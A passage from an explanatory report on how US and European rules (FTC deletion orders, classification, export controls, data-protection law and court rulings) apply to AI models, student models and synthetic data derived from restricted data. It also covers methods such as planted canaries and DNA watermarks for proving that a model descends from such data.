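In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, which had used photographs from its storage app to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric data. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, required the same for models built with data collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face recognition system and any algorithms derived from them, and to tell others who had received them to do the same.

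Such orders are meant to stop a company from keeping the benefit of data it had no right to use. The FTC didn't have to show that anyone could extract a face from Everalbum's model. The orders can therefore cover what a model learned from the data as well as the records themselves, whereas copyright and European data protection law apply to a model only if it still contains the protected material.

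But the orders came from settlements, so no court decided after a full trial how far the FTC's power extends. Each order binds a particular company, usually on the ground that it deceived or harmed consumers. The orders are harder to apply to a student model trained on a deleted model's outputs. Its developer may never have handled the original photographs, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether the student was developed "in part" with them.

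### Classified and export-controlled data

The US rules on classified information already cover material derived from a classified document. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, someone who paraphrases classified information or generates it in a new form must carry over the original markings. If an analyst summarizes a secret report, the summary is also secret, and a model's summary would need the same treatment.

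Weights fit this scheme less easily because the order does not mention them and an official can't read them to see which secrets they contain. The safe course is to give the whole model the highest classification found in its training data and limit its users accordingly, but then one top-secret file could make the model unavailable to thousands of people cleared only for secret material. *AI Data Security*, guidance that US and allied agencies issued in May 2025, similarly advises organizations in general to protect an AI system's output at the same level as its input.

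The executive order also allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the standard for secrecy. A model trained only on public documents might make the same connection. It would have no classified source from which to carry over markings, so an official would have to recognize the danger from what the model can do.

Export controls apply to technical information as well as goods. Showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. If a model trained on missile designs can explain them, sending its weights abroad is hard to distinguish from sending the information. But the regulations don't specify how to treat a model that learned from the designs but doesn't reproduce them.

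The government wrote one rule specifically for model weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department moved to control the export of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The threshold depended only on the amount of computation, so a small model trained on controlled designs would have fallen below it. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

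US export law can also apply to some foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology. The definition covers the immediate product. A model trained on controlled files might fit that definition, but a second model trained on the first one's outputs fits it much less well.

### How far each rule reaches

The table compares the rules and proposals. "Not named" means the rule has no specific provision, though a regulator or court might still apply a broader one.

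| Rule or proposal | Weights | Outputs | Students | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Generative models only | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| UK Biobank | If the model could return or generate participants' data | Must respect minimum group sizes | Not named | If equivalent to participants' data |
| Genomics England | All trained models stay inside | Must pass a check | Not named | Must pass the same check |
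| Bloomfield and colleagues | If trained on high-hazard data | Checked for dangerous content | Not named | Predicted structures of some viral proteins are at level 1 |
| NTI | By risk level | Host screens and monitors requests | Not named | Not named |
| European data protection law | Unless anonymous | If they identify someone | Same test as for any model | If it identifies someone |
| Munich ruling | If the model has memorized a work | If they reproduce a work | Same reasoning would apply | If it reproduces a work |
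| London ruling | Not if the model has never stored a copy | Not decided | Same reasoning would apply | Not decided |
| FTC deletion orders | If built with the data | Depends on the order | Unclear | Depends on the order |
| US classification | If they reveal secrets | If they reveal secrets | If they reveal secrets | If it reveals secrets |
| US export controls | Probably, if they convey controlled information | If they convey controlled information | Unclear | If it conveys controlled information |

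These rules are weakest for student models. European law and the Munich ruling would apply to a student that had memorized a record or a work, but they mostly don't apply to one that has learned only the teacher's capability. The clearest bans on training students are in contracts, such as Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome.

### Proving that a model descends from restricted data

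A rule about descendants is hard to enforce unless someone can identify them. A stolen copy of the weights is the easiest to identify. Models trained separately end up with different weights, even if they have the same design and data, because they start from different random numbers. If a suspect's weights closely match the holder's, one set almost certainly came from the other, and the resemblance usually survives moderate further training. But the holder needs to see the suspect's weights, which may require a court order.

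A student model has its own weights, so the holder has to look for evidence in the student's behaviour. If the student reproduces a long private record exactly, that is strong evidence that the record reached it, but it doesn't show how. The developer might have distilled the holder's model, bought a stolen file, or trained on a document that an employee posted online by mistake.

Membership scores are weaker evidence because the holder needs a comparable model that never saw the record, and such a model may not exist. Jie Zhang and other researchers raised this objection in 2024 and recommended randomly chosen canaries as one way to address it.

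Suppose a hospital writes 100 equally plausible artificial records, picks one at random, and plants it in its data. An innocent model has no reason to prefer the planted record, so the chance that it ranks that one first is 1 in 100. If the hospital does this with k separate sets of m records, the chance that an innocent model picks the planted record in every set is

(1/m)^k.

With three sets of 100, that chance is one in a million. The hospital should give its choices to a third party beforehand, or the suspect could say that the hospital chose the canaries after seeing the results. The hospital could also give each approved user different canaries, which would show whose copy had leaked.

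Bloomfield and colleagues discuss similar marks for pathogen data. Several three-letter sequences of DNA can code for the same building block of a protein, so a holder can hide a pattern in a gene by choosing among them, without changing the protein. The researchers warn that editing or laboratory work can erase these marks, and that someone could plant one to incriminate an innocent party. They also suggest decoys, such as a protein that looks realistic but would not fold. An honest scientist might waste months on a decoy, so holders would have to design them carefully.

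Canaries also become harder to find when a student model is trained on another model's answers. At the rate in Borkar and colleagues' main experiment, a hospital whose model had memorized 100 canaries could expect to find about one in a student, and perhaps none if the student had trained on unrelated questions. A statistical test could detect traces too faint to extract, but the canaries may not affect the model's answers at all if a distiller asks only about public compounds.

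If the student has acquired only a capability, its behaviour may not prove copying. A rival's model might predict toxicity well because it is a copy or because the rival did its own experiments. The holder then needs evidence of how the rival built the model, such as query logs, payment records, emails or staff testimony. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend signed logs of who used the data and when, because a signature makes later tampering detectable. A court could compare such logs with the rival's training records, if the rival kept any.

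Proving that a model no longer exists is even harder. The order against Everalbum required the company to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, because inspecting its computers could not have ruled out a copy elsewhere.
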